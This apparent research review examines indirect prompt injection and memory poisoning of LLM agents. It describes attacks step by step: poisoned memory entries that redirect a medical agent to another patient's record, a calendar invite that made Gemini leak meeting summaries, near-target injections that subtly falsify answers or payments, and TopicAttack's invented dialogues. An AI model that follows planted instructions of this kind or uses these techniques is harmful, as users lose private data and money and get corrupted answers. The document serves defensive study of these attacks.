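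Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker sends ordinary queries about patient A, each followed by an "indication prompt", a false explanation of why the agent should use B's record. If the agent accepts this, the reasoning it stores in memory begins with "bridging steps" that lead from A to B. The attacker then repeats the process with shorter and shorter explanations, and the agent continues to make the switch because the earlier entries serve as examples. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking query about patient A followed by reasoning about patient B. When a user asks a similar question about patient A, the agent retrieves this entry and copies its reasoning, so the entry does not need to contain a command.

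Across three types of agent, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the malicious reasoning, as did 76.8% of later test queries about the victim. But the medical agent's memory held only four records at the start, and the other agents' memories were empty. The researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack queries for each victim with 30 or 50 harmless queries that didn't mention the victim.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) called these conditions idealised and repeated the attack on a medical agent that already had some relevant memories. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six correct records in memory, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, they rose to 38%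 and 27%. The memory then held six correct records and four from the attacker, so the search returned nearly all of them and could no longer keep the malicious ones out.

This was a small study of one pair of patients, with two to four attack queries where Dong and colleagues had used 15. It also measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, rather than by embeddings. Some conditions must have had fewer than the planned 50 runs, because 50 runs cannot give a rate of 6.67%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but Dong and colleagues had already found a similar decline on one of their datasets. As they increased the harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on that dataset but stayed above 80% on two others. They suggest that queries in the dataset with the decline were short and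 similar in structure across patients, so harmless records could more easily outrank the malicious ones. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with a formal guarantee, derives the same diluting effect mathematically.

An attack can succeed even when the agent's memory is already well filled. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack on a memory that already held conversations from 19 subject areas. It succeeded in 76.6% of cases by one measure and 35.6% by another, while three simpler attacks failed completely. The attacker also has to get the agent to store the planted text before the agent can retrieve and use it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that optimises for storage, retrieval and use together. Developers can make storage and retrieval harder for the attacker by having agents store and retrieve less,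 but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that needed no optimised trigger. Its researchers sent the target a calendar invitation with an instruction in the event's description. The instruction took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the planted description. It then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the user a harmless reply. The Hacker News reported that in many company calendars the attacker could see the new event. Google has since fixed the problem.

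The planted text applied to any question about the calendar, so the attacker didn't have to predict the user's wording. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), Gemini reads event titles, descriptions, attendees and times to answer questions about a schedule. This doesn't establish that Gemini ranked events by embeddings, and the invitation may have reached the model simply because it was in the calendar. An attacker who knows where an assistant looks for a certain kind of question can put text there and wait for the user to ask one. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* adds that the instruction was plausible as a request from the user, which may have helped get the model to obey it. Miggo showed that the attack could work, but a single demonstration isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

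### Search and attention

Embedding search and attention both use the product of two vectors to measure a match, and some researchers treat attention as a form of memory retrieval. But the search compares whole passages with the question, and only the top K passages enter the context. Attention then compares individual tokens within the context, and each head learns its own way of matching them. A trigger that brings an email to the top of the search results may therefore do nothing to draw attention away from the user's instruction.

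An experiment that measures only the final success rate cannot separate similarity's effect on the search from its effect on the model. If on-topic attacks succeed more often in a system with search, the reason may be that the search selected them more often. To test whether similarity affects which instruction the model follows, researchers need to put the planted text in the context every time, as AgentDojo and most other benchmarks do.

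## Are planted requests that stay close to the user's task followed more often?

NTBench, a benchmark from October 2026, places each planted instruction directly in the material a model reads, so attacks don't have to be retrieved by a search to reach the model. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to test near-target attacks, whose results resemble a legitimate answer. All seven models followed these attacks more often than attacks with unrelated goals. The two sets of attacks also differed in other ways, so resemblance may not explain the whole gap.

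### What counts as a near target

The definition starts from a reference outcome, y_ref, which is one legitimate way to complete the user's task. It assumes some measure d of how much two outcomes differ in content and structure. The near targets are then

{y : d(y, y_ref) ≤ ε} ∩ D

where ε is a chosen distance and D is the set of outcomes that are incorrect or harmful for that task.

Suppose the reference is a correct summary of the emails about the office move, and d counts the facts that differ. With ε = 1, a summary that gives the price as 2,000 dollars instead of 12,000 is a near target. A summary that words the same facts differently is within ε of the reference but isn't in D, because it is also a correct answer. A poem is in D but is too far from the reference. Only the attacker's goal has to be close to the reference, so an attack still counts as successful if the model makes the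 requested error, even if the rest of its answer differs from the reference.

Gong and colleagues asked a language model to make small changes and then checked the results indirectly, without choosing a measure d or enforcing a value of ε. For the language tasks, they compared the average log-probabilities that one model, Meta-SecAlign, assigned to each target and its reference answer when given the task without an attack. A small gap means that the two are almost equally likely as responses from that model. Across three groups of tasks, the median gap was 52.9–74.2% smaller for incorrect near targets than for unrelated ones, and 44.7–61.3% smaller for harmful near targets.

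### Building and checking the attacks

For each language task, Gong and colleagues used the answer a model gave without an attack as the reference. For each agent task, they used the next step in the benchmark's own correct solution. A generator model received the user's request, the surrounding material and the reference, then wrote pairs, each with an attack target and an instruction meant to produce it.

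The benchmark has two tracks. In the incorrect track, the generator makes a small change that matters to the task. For example, if the correct answer names two hormones, the target may name only one. In the harmful track, someone who relies on the result must end up worse off, such as by losing money or data. One AgentDojo user asks for a recurring payment of 50. An incorrect target moves the payment date by a day, and a harmful target raises the amount to 51. The unrelated attack on the same task changes the user's password.

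A small change may still leave an acceptable answer, so the targets had to pass several checks. A judge model decided whether targets were incorrect or harmful, except that for incorrect targets in agent tasks, a rule rejected any action that appeared later in the correct solution. The researchers also discarded any agent-task target that another model failed to produce when told to follow the planted instruction. Three experts then reviewed 600 of the remaining targets. A majority confirmed 91.3% of the incorrect targets and 86.7% of the harmful ones for language tasks, and 98.0% of the incorrect targets and 92.0% of the harmful ones for agent tasks.

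The language tasks used 1,399 samples from ten datasets covering question answering, extraction, summarisation and code completion. The agent tasks came from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some third-party instructions are useful. Each attack was a single instruction with no fake markup or jailbreak text. In the language tasks, most models received a system message saying that tool data was untrusted, while Meta-SecAlign received the document in a message role reserved for untrusted data.

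Each sample allowed three attempts per track, with a different instruction each time. For comparison, Gong and colleagues drew three fixed-target instructions, whose goals did not depend on the user's task, from an existing collection of 1,700 or from the agent benchmarks. A sample counted as a success if at least one attempt worked and the model did not make the same deviation in a run without an attack. The researchers used the same attacks on all the models and did not adapt them to any model.

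### Higher success rates on all seven models

The table gives the percentage of samples in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Each cell lists the percentages for fixed targets, incorrect near targets and harmful near targets, in that order.

| Model | Language tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 / 36.7 / 18.4 | 1.6 / 21.5 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 31.6 / 21.1 |
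| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 / 33.0 / 13.9 | 2.3 / 32.4 / 5.7 | 2.1 / 32.0 / 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 / 9.6 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 10.9 / 4.1 | 1.0 / 16.8 / 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 / 19.2 / 4.1 | 1.5 / 7.5 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 16.5 / 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 / 35.7 / 12.7 | 4.4 / 27.6 / 12.8 | 0.0 / 41.0 / 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 / 51.3 / 32.8 | 5.9 / 32.2 / 8.3 | 1.0 / 43.4 / 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 / 36.2 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 16.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 35.3 / 11.8 |

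On the language tasks, attacks with incorrect targets succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than attacks with fixed targets, and those with harmful targets succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to follow the user's instruction over a planted one, resisted nearly all the fixed-target attacks but followed an incorrect near-target attack in more than a third of samples. A low success rate for unrelated attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to an attack that slightly falsifies its answer.

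Incorrect targets succeeded more often than fixed ones in all 70 combinations of model and language dataset. Harmful targets succeeded more often in 63, equally often in two and less often in five. Those five were all for Claude Opus 5, whose overall rate for harmful targets was only 1.7 points above its rate for fixed ones, so at least for this model, staying close to the task gave harmful requests little advantage.

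The judge model also made mistakes. Its verdicts differed from the experts' majority on 8% of the incorrect near-target runs they reviewed and 9% of the fixed-target runs. Errors at these rates make small differences between models uncertain, but they could hardly explain a gap of 30 points.

### What else differed from the fixed targets?

Near targets may succeed because they seem less harmful. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 185 planted tasks and found that harmfulness made a large difference. Llama 3 carried out 48.44% of the tasks that complied with usage policies and 13.29% of those that violated them. For GPT-5-mini, the rates were 43.14% and 10.26%. The harmful track in NTBench only partly controls for this. Its targets have harmful consequences, but the generator had to make each instruction read like a legitimate request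 and leave the consequence unstated, so a model might miss the harm. But some fixed targets were also fairly harmless, such as praise for a brand of hardware, so harm probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The kind of action the attacker wants also matters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, allowed up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original attack text and then revising it. With these revisions, the success rates against Claude Sonnet 5 were 40.57% for attacks that only changed an answer and 7.90% for those that changed something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The kind of action cannot explain much of the gap on NTBench's language tasks, where all the attacks change only text, but it could contribute to the gap on the agent tasks, where some near targets are final answers.

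*BrowseSafe++* also shows how much the attacker's wording matters. The original texts succeeded on at most 4.00% of tasks and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%, depending on the model. The low rates for fixed targets in NTBench come from single instructions that nobody had revised in this way. A more persistent attacker might get the same models to pursue unrelated goals much more often.

Variety among the near-target instructions can't be the main reason for the gap between near-target and fixed-target attacks. The three near-target instructions for a sample had to ask for different changes, which gave the attacker three distinct chances, but the gap also appears in single attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 15.9% of the individual incorrect near-target attacks on language tasks and 0.1% of the fixed-target ones. For every model, one incorrect near-target attempt succeeded more often than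 three fixed-target attempts together.

An advantage from the reference answer is harder to rule out. The generator of near-target instructions was given the user's request, the document and the reference answer, while the fixed-target instructions were written without knowledge of the task. Near-target instructions could therefore name the right people, quantities and tools. For agent tasks, one of the prompts also required wording that matched the style and formatting of the surrounding material. If only near-target instructions went through this step, they had an advantage in style as well as in the result they requested.

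The reference also steers the generator toward outcomes that the model is already fairly likely to produce. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a small error unprompted and a 0.1% chance of writing an unrelated advertisement. If a planted sentence multiplies the odds of either outcome by 20, the error's chance rises to 69% and the advertisement's to only 2%. The sentence has the same influence in both cases, but the error was more likely to begin with. Excluding errors that appear in a single run without an attack does not remove this advantage.

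Some near-target attacks may also work by misinforming the model. For agent tasks, the generator could write that a detail in the user's request was wrong and give a replacement. A model might accept this as a real correction, much as an assistant should notice when a removal firm changes its price in a later email. PoisonedRAG had already shown that planting false information without any commands can change a model's answers. Testing a version of each NTBench attack that stated the false detail without asking for anything would show how much of the effect came from misinformation.

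On the agent tasks, the two kinds of attack also had different success criteria. A near-target attack usually needed one tool call with the right arguments, whereas a fixed-target attack had to produce the required change in the simulated environment. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not claim that near-target construction makes a given attacker goal easier to achieve. They also leave open how distance from the reference affects the chance of success. Their benchmark mainly shows that tests with unrelated goals miss many failures.

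### Requests that seem like the next step

Results from agents that use several tools are similarly hard to interpret, because the agent may never reach the planted instruction. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted instructions in the results of successive tool calls, using 20 scenarios that each had a normal sequence of three tools. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, followed the planted instruction in 60% of runs when it was in the first tool's result, 20% for the second and 10% for the third. It often finished the task before calling the later tools. In the runs where it reached the planted text, it followed the instruction in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7 respectively. Position may therefore also have affected whether the model obeyed, but these numbers are small.

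Five scenarios never produced a successful attack in this test. Rashidi suggests that the planted actions in these scenarios had little to do with the user's tasks. In one of these scenarios, the user wanted a thank-you email sent to the team, and the attacker wanted a hidden copy sent to a stranger. In a scenario where the attack worked, the user wanted a summary of a financial report, and the attacker wanted the report sent to a supposed regulator, which is a plausible next step after finding and reading it.

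Rashidi noticed this pattern after the experiment and calls semantic distance an uncontrolled confound. The five scenarios also involved destructive or sensitive actions, which safety training may have suppressed. In two of them, when the instruction was planted in the first tool result, the agent called no tools and so never saw the attack. The article states that no wording worked in any of the five scenarios. But its counts show that two of the other wordings succeeded in three of the four data-deletion scenarios, so the attack must have succeeded in at least one of the two deletion scenarios among those five.

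One part of the study comes closer to testing the relation to the task. Rashidi kept the attacker's action and destination the same in each scenario and changed the wording around them. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs. When the text presented the same action as part of giving a complete response, it succeeded in 11. Two wordings with no such link to the task, claiming authority and assigning the agent a new role, succeeded in 12 and 15 runs. A link to the task may have helped, but with only 20 runs for each wording, the difference from the plain request could be due to chance.

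In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a planted instruction, partly because it did not always see one. When the instruction was in the first tool's result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it never received the instruction. In the other 11 runs, it did not act on the instruction.

### Simple instructions and open-ended applications

Cui and colleagues credited resemblance for a different result, the higher success rate of simple attack instructions compared with complex ones. An attack instruction is the text that tries to get the model to do the planted task. They combined 37 applications, 185 planted tasks and 21 attack instructions, making 143,745 queries. Five simple instructions came from Liu and colleagues, and the 16 complex ones included role-playing jailbreaks and an automatically optimised string. On Llama 3, the simple instructions succeeded 39.71%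 of the time and the complex ones 24.63%. On the newer GPT-5-mini, the rates were 32.05% and 21.74%.

They propose that simple instructions are more like ordinary user input and so less likely to trigger a model's defences. They also suggest that safety training has covered complex instructions more thoroughly, which would produce the same result. They did not measure how similar either group was to real user messages, and the simple group included commands to ignore earlier instructions and false claims that the task was complete, which few users write. The finding shows that elaborate attacks can be less effective, but resemblance to user input is only one possible reason.

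Comparing applications gives somewhat better evidence about the effect of topic. Cui and colleagues compared 30 system prompts from real custom chatbots with seven laboratory tasks such as spam detection. Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded 28.3% of the time in the real applications and 6.62% in the laboratory tasks. In the study's main tests, which used older models, attacks succeeded 63.24% of the time against a virtual-girlfriend chatbot, which was among the easiest targets, and 5.95% of the time against a spam detector. Almost any request can fit into an open-ended conversation, but the spam detector could give only two answers, so its strict output format may have protected it regardless of topic.

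Differences in harm can't explain the older result of Li and colleagues, because their related questions and unrelated tasks were both harmless. But the related questions may have been easier, since the passage contained their answers.

### Has any study changed similarity alone?

None of these studies isolates similarity. The closest is a test of Jev, a commercial decision model that assigns probabilities to a list of permitted actions and doesn't write text. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) kept the attacker's instruction the same in 510 cases and varied a short phrase before it, which described what followed as additional, related or directly related material. Compared with "additional", "related" lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.0025 and "directly related" raised it by 0.0030. Both changes were smaller than 0.02, which Wu and Lim had set before the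 experiment as the smallest effect that would matter.

This is good evidence that claiming relatedness did little to Jev. It doesn't show what happens when a request really is related to the task, and a model that writes text may respond differently. Jev was also hard to attack. It chose the attacker's action in only 1.8% of cases with the original text, so the claim of relatedness had little chance to change the chosen action.

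Some attacks link the planted request to the user's task more convincingly. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives matched examples of attacks that seek the same action. The blunt attack orders the action outright, while the successful one presents it as a small step in the user's task. TopicAttack changes the subject gradually for a similar purpose. The matched examples show that the approach can work, but the paper presents them as illustrations and does not estimate how often it works.

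A better experiment would use each planted instruction as its own control. Suppose a mailbox contains one thread about the office move and another about catering. User task A is to summarise the first thread and task B the second. Planted instruction a is to send the removal firm's quotation to an outside address, and instruction b is to send the caterer's quotation to the same address. The researchers would test all four combinations, with the planted line in the same position under the same tool tag. They could then calculate the effect of topic as

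½[ASR(A,a) + ASR(B,b)] − ½[ASR(A,b) + ASR(B,a)]

If the success rates were 30% and 26% for the matching pairs and 10% and 14% for the mismatched pairs, the effect would be 28 − 12 = 16 percentage points. Each instruction and each user task appears once in a matching pair and once in a mismatched pair, so this result cannot come solely from a difference between the user tasks or from how harmful or easy the two instructions are. To avoid depending on one pair of topics, the researchers would need many such sets and several models. They would also need to check how often each model carried out the same action when the user asked for it.

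Similarity of result is harder to isolate. A false removal price deceives someone who asked for that price, but may only puzzle someone who asked about catering. Moving the instruction to a different task therefore changes its harm as well as its similarity. The researchers could ask people to rate the harm of each pairing of instruction and task, and compare only pairings with similar ratings. They could then vary, in several steps, how far the false answer is from the correct one. A version that gave the false price without an instruction would also show whether the model was following a command or relying on a false statement.

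### More willing or less suspicious?

Even a clear effect of similarity would have two possible explanations. A model may be more likely to carry out a request that fits its current task, or less likely to identify the request as an attack. Suppose a model identifies half of all unrelated requests as attacks and follows none of them, but follows 40% of the other half. The attack success rate is then 20%. Similar requests could raise it to 30% if the model identified only a quarter of them as attacks, or if it still identified half but followed 60% of the rest.

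Greater willingness is plausible because models also act on instructions that nobody planted as an attack. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) argues that real failures often come from harmless text left in a document, such as to-do notes and formatting hints. Failure to detect an attack cannot explain these cases, since there was no attack. Conversely, a model may ignore an unrelated request without recognising it as illegitimate. Rashidi calls this incidental bypass and distinguishes it from principled rejection, but the study counted tool calls and could not separate the two.

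A small demonstration with an algebra quiz shows that a model can notice something odd about a request and still carry it out. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving Claude and Codex two versions of a PDF that looked the same. Both had five visible problems and an optional challenge, but one also had a sixth problem in its text layer, which software could read but a person could not see. The user asked for a complete answer sheet.

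Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly, and neither added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version. Both mentioned that the problem was not part of the visible quiz. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as document content and not as instructions, but then solved the problem. The hidden text also included a request for the assistant's identity, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a request to use a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly acted on these.

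The sixth problem resembled the visible ones in topic, format and expected result, while the other requests did not. This does not establish that similarity made the assistants willing to do extra work. They could have noticed that the problem was hidden without suspecting an attack, and an extra algebra problem is harmless. Including it was also a reasonable reading of a request for a complete answer sheet. Howard recorded only one run for each assistant with each version, so the demonstration shows that assistants can answer a hidden problem but not how often they do.

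To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the four-combination experiment twice, the second time telling the model which sentence came from an outsider. If similarity works by making requests look less suspicious, this information should remove most of the advantage of the matching requests. If the model is simply more likely to do related work, it should still follow the matching requests more often than the mismatched ones. The general warning in NTBench's language tasks was a weaker test because it labeled tool data untrusted without identifying the planted sentence.

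## What happens to attention when the model follows the planted instruction?

Just before an assistant writes the first word of its reply, each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in its input. In the office-move example, these tokens come from the manager's request, the removal firm's emails and the stranger's planted line. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared this division for harmless and attacked inputs. During an attack, certain heads gave less attention to the user's instruction and more to the planted one. They called this the distraction effect and proposed that it is why models follow planted instructions. Later experiments confirm that attention matters, but the amount of attention a sentence receives is a poor guide to how much it influences the answer.

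### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its reply at that position. For head h in layer l, they added up the weights on the tokens of the user's instruction:

Attn(l,h) = Σ αᵢ(l,h), for every token i in the instruction

Here αᵢ is the head's attention weight on token i, so the result is the share of the head's attention that goes to the instruction. On Llama 3 8B, some heads, mainly in the early and middle layers, had a much lower share for attacked inputs than for harmless ones.

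They also compared the five attacks that Liu and colleagues had formalised, from the bare command to the combined attack. This time they summed the attention to the user's instruction over all the heads in the model. The more successful attacks left less attention on the user's instruction.

The more successful attacks also contain more text, which could itself draw attention away from the original instruction. Hung and colleagues checked this by giving the model longer and longer harmless data, and attention to the original instruction fell only slightly. A more serious weakness is that they compared five attack templates, which differ in many ways, rather than successful and failed attempts with the same template. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a given attempt is more likely to succeed when it draws more attention.

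### A detector built from a few heads

Most heads show little or no distraction effect, so Hung and colleagues needed a rule for choosing the ones that do. They had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences as harmless data and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple ignore attack. The genuine instruction was to say a random word. For each head, they then calculated

score = (μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A)

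where μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction for the harmless inputs, and μ_A and σ_A are the same for the attacked ones. They kept the heads with a score above zero and set k to 4. A head passes only if its attention falls by a wide margin compared with its normal variation.

Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on harmless inputs and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. Its score is (0.60 − 4 × 0.03) − (0.20 + 4 × 0.04) = 0.12, so it passes. Another head averages 0.50 and 0.30, with both standard deviations at 0.03. Its score is (0.50 − 4 × 0.03) − (0.30 + 4 × 0.03) = −0.04, so it fails, even though its attention also fell.

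To test a new input, the detector averages Attn(l,h) over the chosen heads. It rejects the input if this average, called the focus score, is below a threshold. The detector adds almost no computation because the model already computes the attention weights, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Hung and colleagues tested their attention-based detector on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. On the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, the AUROC was 1.00 for four of the models and 0.99 for Gemma 2. On a second dataset, from deepset, it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Prompt-Guard, Meta's attack-detection classifier, scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second.

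Injections could be detected from very few attention heads. On the deepset data, averaging over all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.821, while using only the 0.3% selected with k = 4, about three heads, gave 0.986. With k = 5, only about one head remained and the AUROC fell to 0.869. On Qwen2, the heads with the largest differences were mostly the same for both datasets and for the sentences GPT-4 had written.

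These results are strong evidence that some heads respond to planted instructions, but weaker evidence that this response makes the model obey them. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the attacks succeeded. The templates had different success rates on Llama 3, so some attacks must have failed. Yet an AUROC of 1.00 means that almost every attack had a lower focus score than the harmless inputs, so attention to the user's instruction must have fallen in many cases where the model still followed that instruction.

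The effect also doesn't seem to depend on two similar instructions competing, since the planted text drew attention away from whatever was in the instruction's place. The deepset data came without user instructions, so Hung and colleagues supplied a dummy one. When they tried different dummies on Qwen2, the AUROC stayed between 0.893 and 0.979. Some of the dummies were not instructions, including one that named the day of the week and gave an AUROC of 0.965.

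### TopicAttack

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TopicAttack*, designed an attack based on similarity of topic and then examined its effect on attention. They suspected that earlier attacks often failed because the planted instruction was unrelated to the text around it. Their attacker doesn't know the user's question but knows the document that will contain the instruction, and the question is probably about that document.

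The attack adds three things to the document:

1. An invented conversation between a user and an assistant. It opens with a brief assistant reply, as if the model had already answered the real question. Five exchanges follow, the first about the document's subject and the last about the attacker's.
2. The planted instruction, written as the invented user's next message.
3. A reminder that the model should follow only this instruction and treat any later text as data.

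In the emails about the office move, the invented user might first ask about the removal date, then about insurance and paperwork, and finally ask the assistant to send the quotation to an outside address. GPT-4o writes the conversation. The attacker makes up labels for the speakers because they don't know the application's real role tags.

The main tests used 900 questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, with planted requests for phishing links, advertisements and propaganda. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in percent, first for the combined attack and then for TopicAttack. Two of the defences change only the prompt, one by repeating the user's question after the document and the other by putting a marker between the document's words. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to ignore planted instructions.

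| Model | No defence | Question repeated | Words marked | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.7 → 87.9 | 49.9 → 79.8 | 78.6 → 83.3 | 16.7 → 98.7 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 92.0 → 99.2 | 52.0 → 68.6 | 96.0 → 99.4 | 82.8 → 99.2 | 0.6 → 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 → 96.4 | 42.2 → 79.7 | 88.3 → 92.7 | 56.0 → 98.2 | 1.7 → 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.8 → 96.8 | 33.2 → 60.4 | 85.7 → 97.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
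| GPT-4o | 96.0 → 100.0 | 9.0 → 60.4 | 22.7 → 99.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 → 100.0 | 16.2 → 61.9 | 17.3 → 98.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

Against undefended models, the combined attack worked so often that TopicAttack had little room to do better. Its advantage was much larger against defended models. SecAlign stopped nearly every combined attack on all three models it protected, but it stopped TopicAttack only on Llama 3 8B. The models trained with StruQ followed TopicAttack at least as often as the undefended ones did. In this study, both defences had trained the models only on bare commands, so the models had never learned to resist an invented conversation.

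TopicAttack also worked on agents. In 510 InjecAgent cases with harmful requests, such as giving a stranger access to a smart lock, GPT-4.1 obeyed TopicAttack 78.6% of the time and each of the five older attacks at most 55.7% of the time. Against large open models, TopicAttack had the highest success rate in only 8 of 12 combinations of model and defence, and the older attacks already succeeded in most cases when those models were undefended. The newest model in these tests, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so current models may respond quite differently.

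### Which part of TopicAttack works?

Removing the reminder barely changed the attack's success rate on undefended models, but lowered it substantially when the question was repeated as a defense. On Llama 3.1 8B with questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the rate fell from 72.7% to 46.8%. On the same model with SecAlign and the SQuAD questions, it fell from 90.7% to 59.9%. That is still far above the combined attack's 1.7%, so the invented conversation must have contributed a good deal by itself.

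The speaker labels don't explain the difference. *TopicAttack* reports that adding the same labels to the older fake-completion attack raised its success rate in some settings and lowered it in others. On Llama 3 8B with no defence, the rate fell from 84.7% to 55.4%.

Neither test isolates the effect of gradually changing the subject. Chen and colleagues would have needed a second conversation of the same length that stayed on the document's subject until the planted instruction, or one with the exchanges in random order. Without such a comparison, we can't rule out that five exchanges on any subject would have worked as well. In the earlier ChatInject experiments, plain invented dialogues greatly increased the success rate on some models, even though they argued for the attacker's task without starting from the user's topic.

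The last exchanges may also give the model an answer to copy. In the published phishing example, the invented assistant recommends the attacker's web address before the planted instruction to provide it. An attack counted as successful if the address appeared in the reply, so the model would only have to repeat it from the conversation.

An attack can succeed without resembling the document. Chen and colleagues also tested GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find an effective string of tokens, usually gibberish. On Llama 3 8B without a defence, GCG succeeded 96.1% of the time, more often than TopicAttack. When the application repeated the user's question, GCG fell to 20.0% while TopicAttack stayed at 79.8%. The smoother attack may therefore be harder to stop, even if it is no more effective against an undefended model.

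### The ratio of attention

Chen and colleagues then measured two things that might explain the attack's success. The first was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a stretch of text is to a language model given what came before. The planted instruction had a lower perplexity in TopicAttack, as they had intended. The second was the ratio

R = average attention to the planted instruction / average attention to the user's instruction

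If the planted instruction receives an average attention of 0.06 and the user's instruction receives 0.02, the ratio R is 3. The ratio tended to be higher for more successful attacks, and was highest for TopicAttack on undefended models and on models with either training-based defence. Chen and colleagues concluded that TopicAttack succeeded because of this shift in attention.

This agrees with what Hung and colleagues found but has the same weakness. The published comparison is between whole attacks that differ in length, format and wording, and any of those differences could affect both attention and obedience. A better test would have compared R with and without the reminder, to show whether the reminder held attention on the planted instruction as intended.

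The finding also suggests that TopicAttack should be easy to detect, since it shifts more attention than the older attacks do. Chen and colleagues did not test TopicAttack against the detector from *Attention Tracker*.

### The defence that received most attention

If attention decided which instruction a model followed, a warning that attracted a lot of attention should leave less for the attacker's instruction. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, examined this in models that grade students' work, where the attacker was a student who added text to an answer to get a higher score. Across five models and 30 questions, with 100 real answers to each question, an average of 56.9% of attacks raised the score. Any rise counted as a success, so this figure may include some chance variation between gradings.

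For one model, Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues averaged the attention to each sentence over all layers and heads. They saw a small distraction effect, in which a planted instruction lowered attention to the sentences of the grading rubric by about 0.001, compared with 0.0002 elsewhere. The planted instruction also received more attention than the rubric. They then added one of three defence prompts.

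| Defence prompt | Position | Attention it received | Attention left on the planted instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the student's answer is untrusted data | Before the answer | 0.0733 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Lists common tricks and says to disregard them | After the answer | 0.0712 | 0.0151 | 28% |
| Restates the rubric and the allowed scores | After the answer | About 0.090 | 0.0143 | 32% |

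The third prompt received the most attention, but the first reduced attention to the planted instruction the most. So a defence's effect does not depend only on how much attention it receives. Li and colleagues suggest that the first prompt did better because it came before the student's answer. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so a warning must come before the answer to change how the model processes the planted words. A later warning can affect only what the model does with them afterwards.

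This explanation is plausible, but the three prompts also differed in wording, and nobody tested the first one with it placed after the answer. The comparison covers only one small model and three prompts. It also measures suppression by attention to the planted instruction rather than by the change in the student's score, so it cannot show which prompt best protected the grades.

In another attack from the same study, the student's text contained 32 invented examples of graded answers, all with full marks, and no command for a defence prompt to suppress. Real grading systems often include such examples to show the model how to mark, so the attack imitated a legitimate part of the prompt. With defence prompts in place, it raised the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40.1% of cases, compared with 3.3% for handwritten instructions. Imitating the format of real examples seems to have helped,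 though the number of examples may have mattered more. Li and colleagues did not report how this attack affected attention.

### Weight and influence

The attention weights are only half of what determines a head's output. The full formula, in the notation of the earlier example, is

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the value vector for token i, the information the head takes from that token. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the planted line and 0.3 to the manager's request. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, they contribute vectors of length 0.07 and 0.6. The manager's request contributes far more, despite receiving less than half as much attention. An extreme case is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention without contributing much information. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, note that the marker at the start of the input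 usually has this role.

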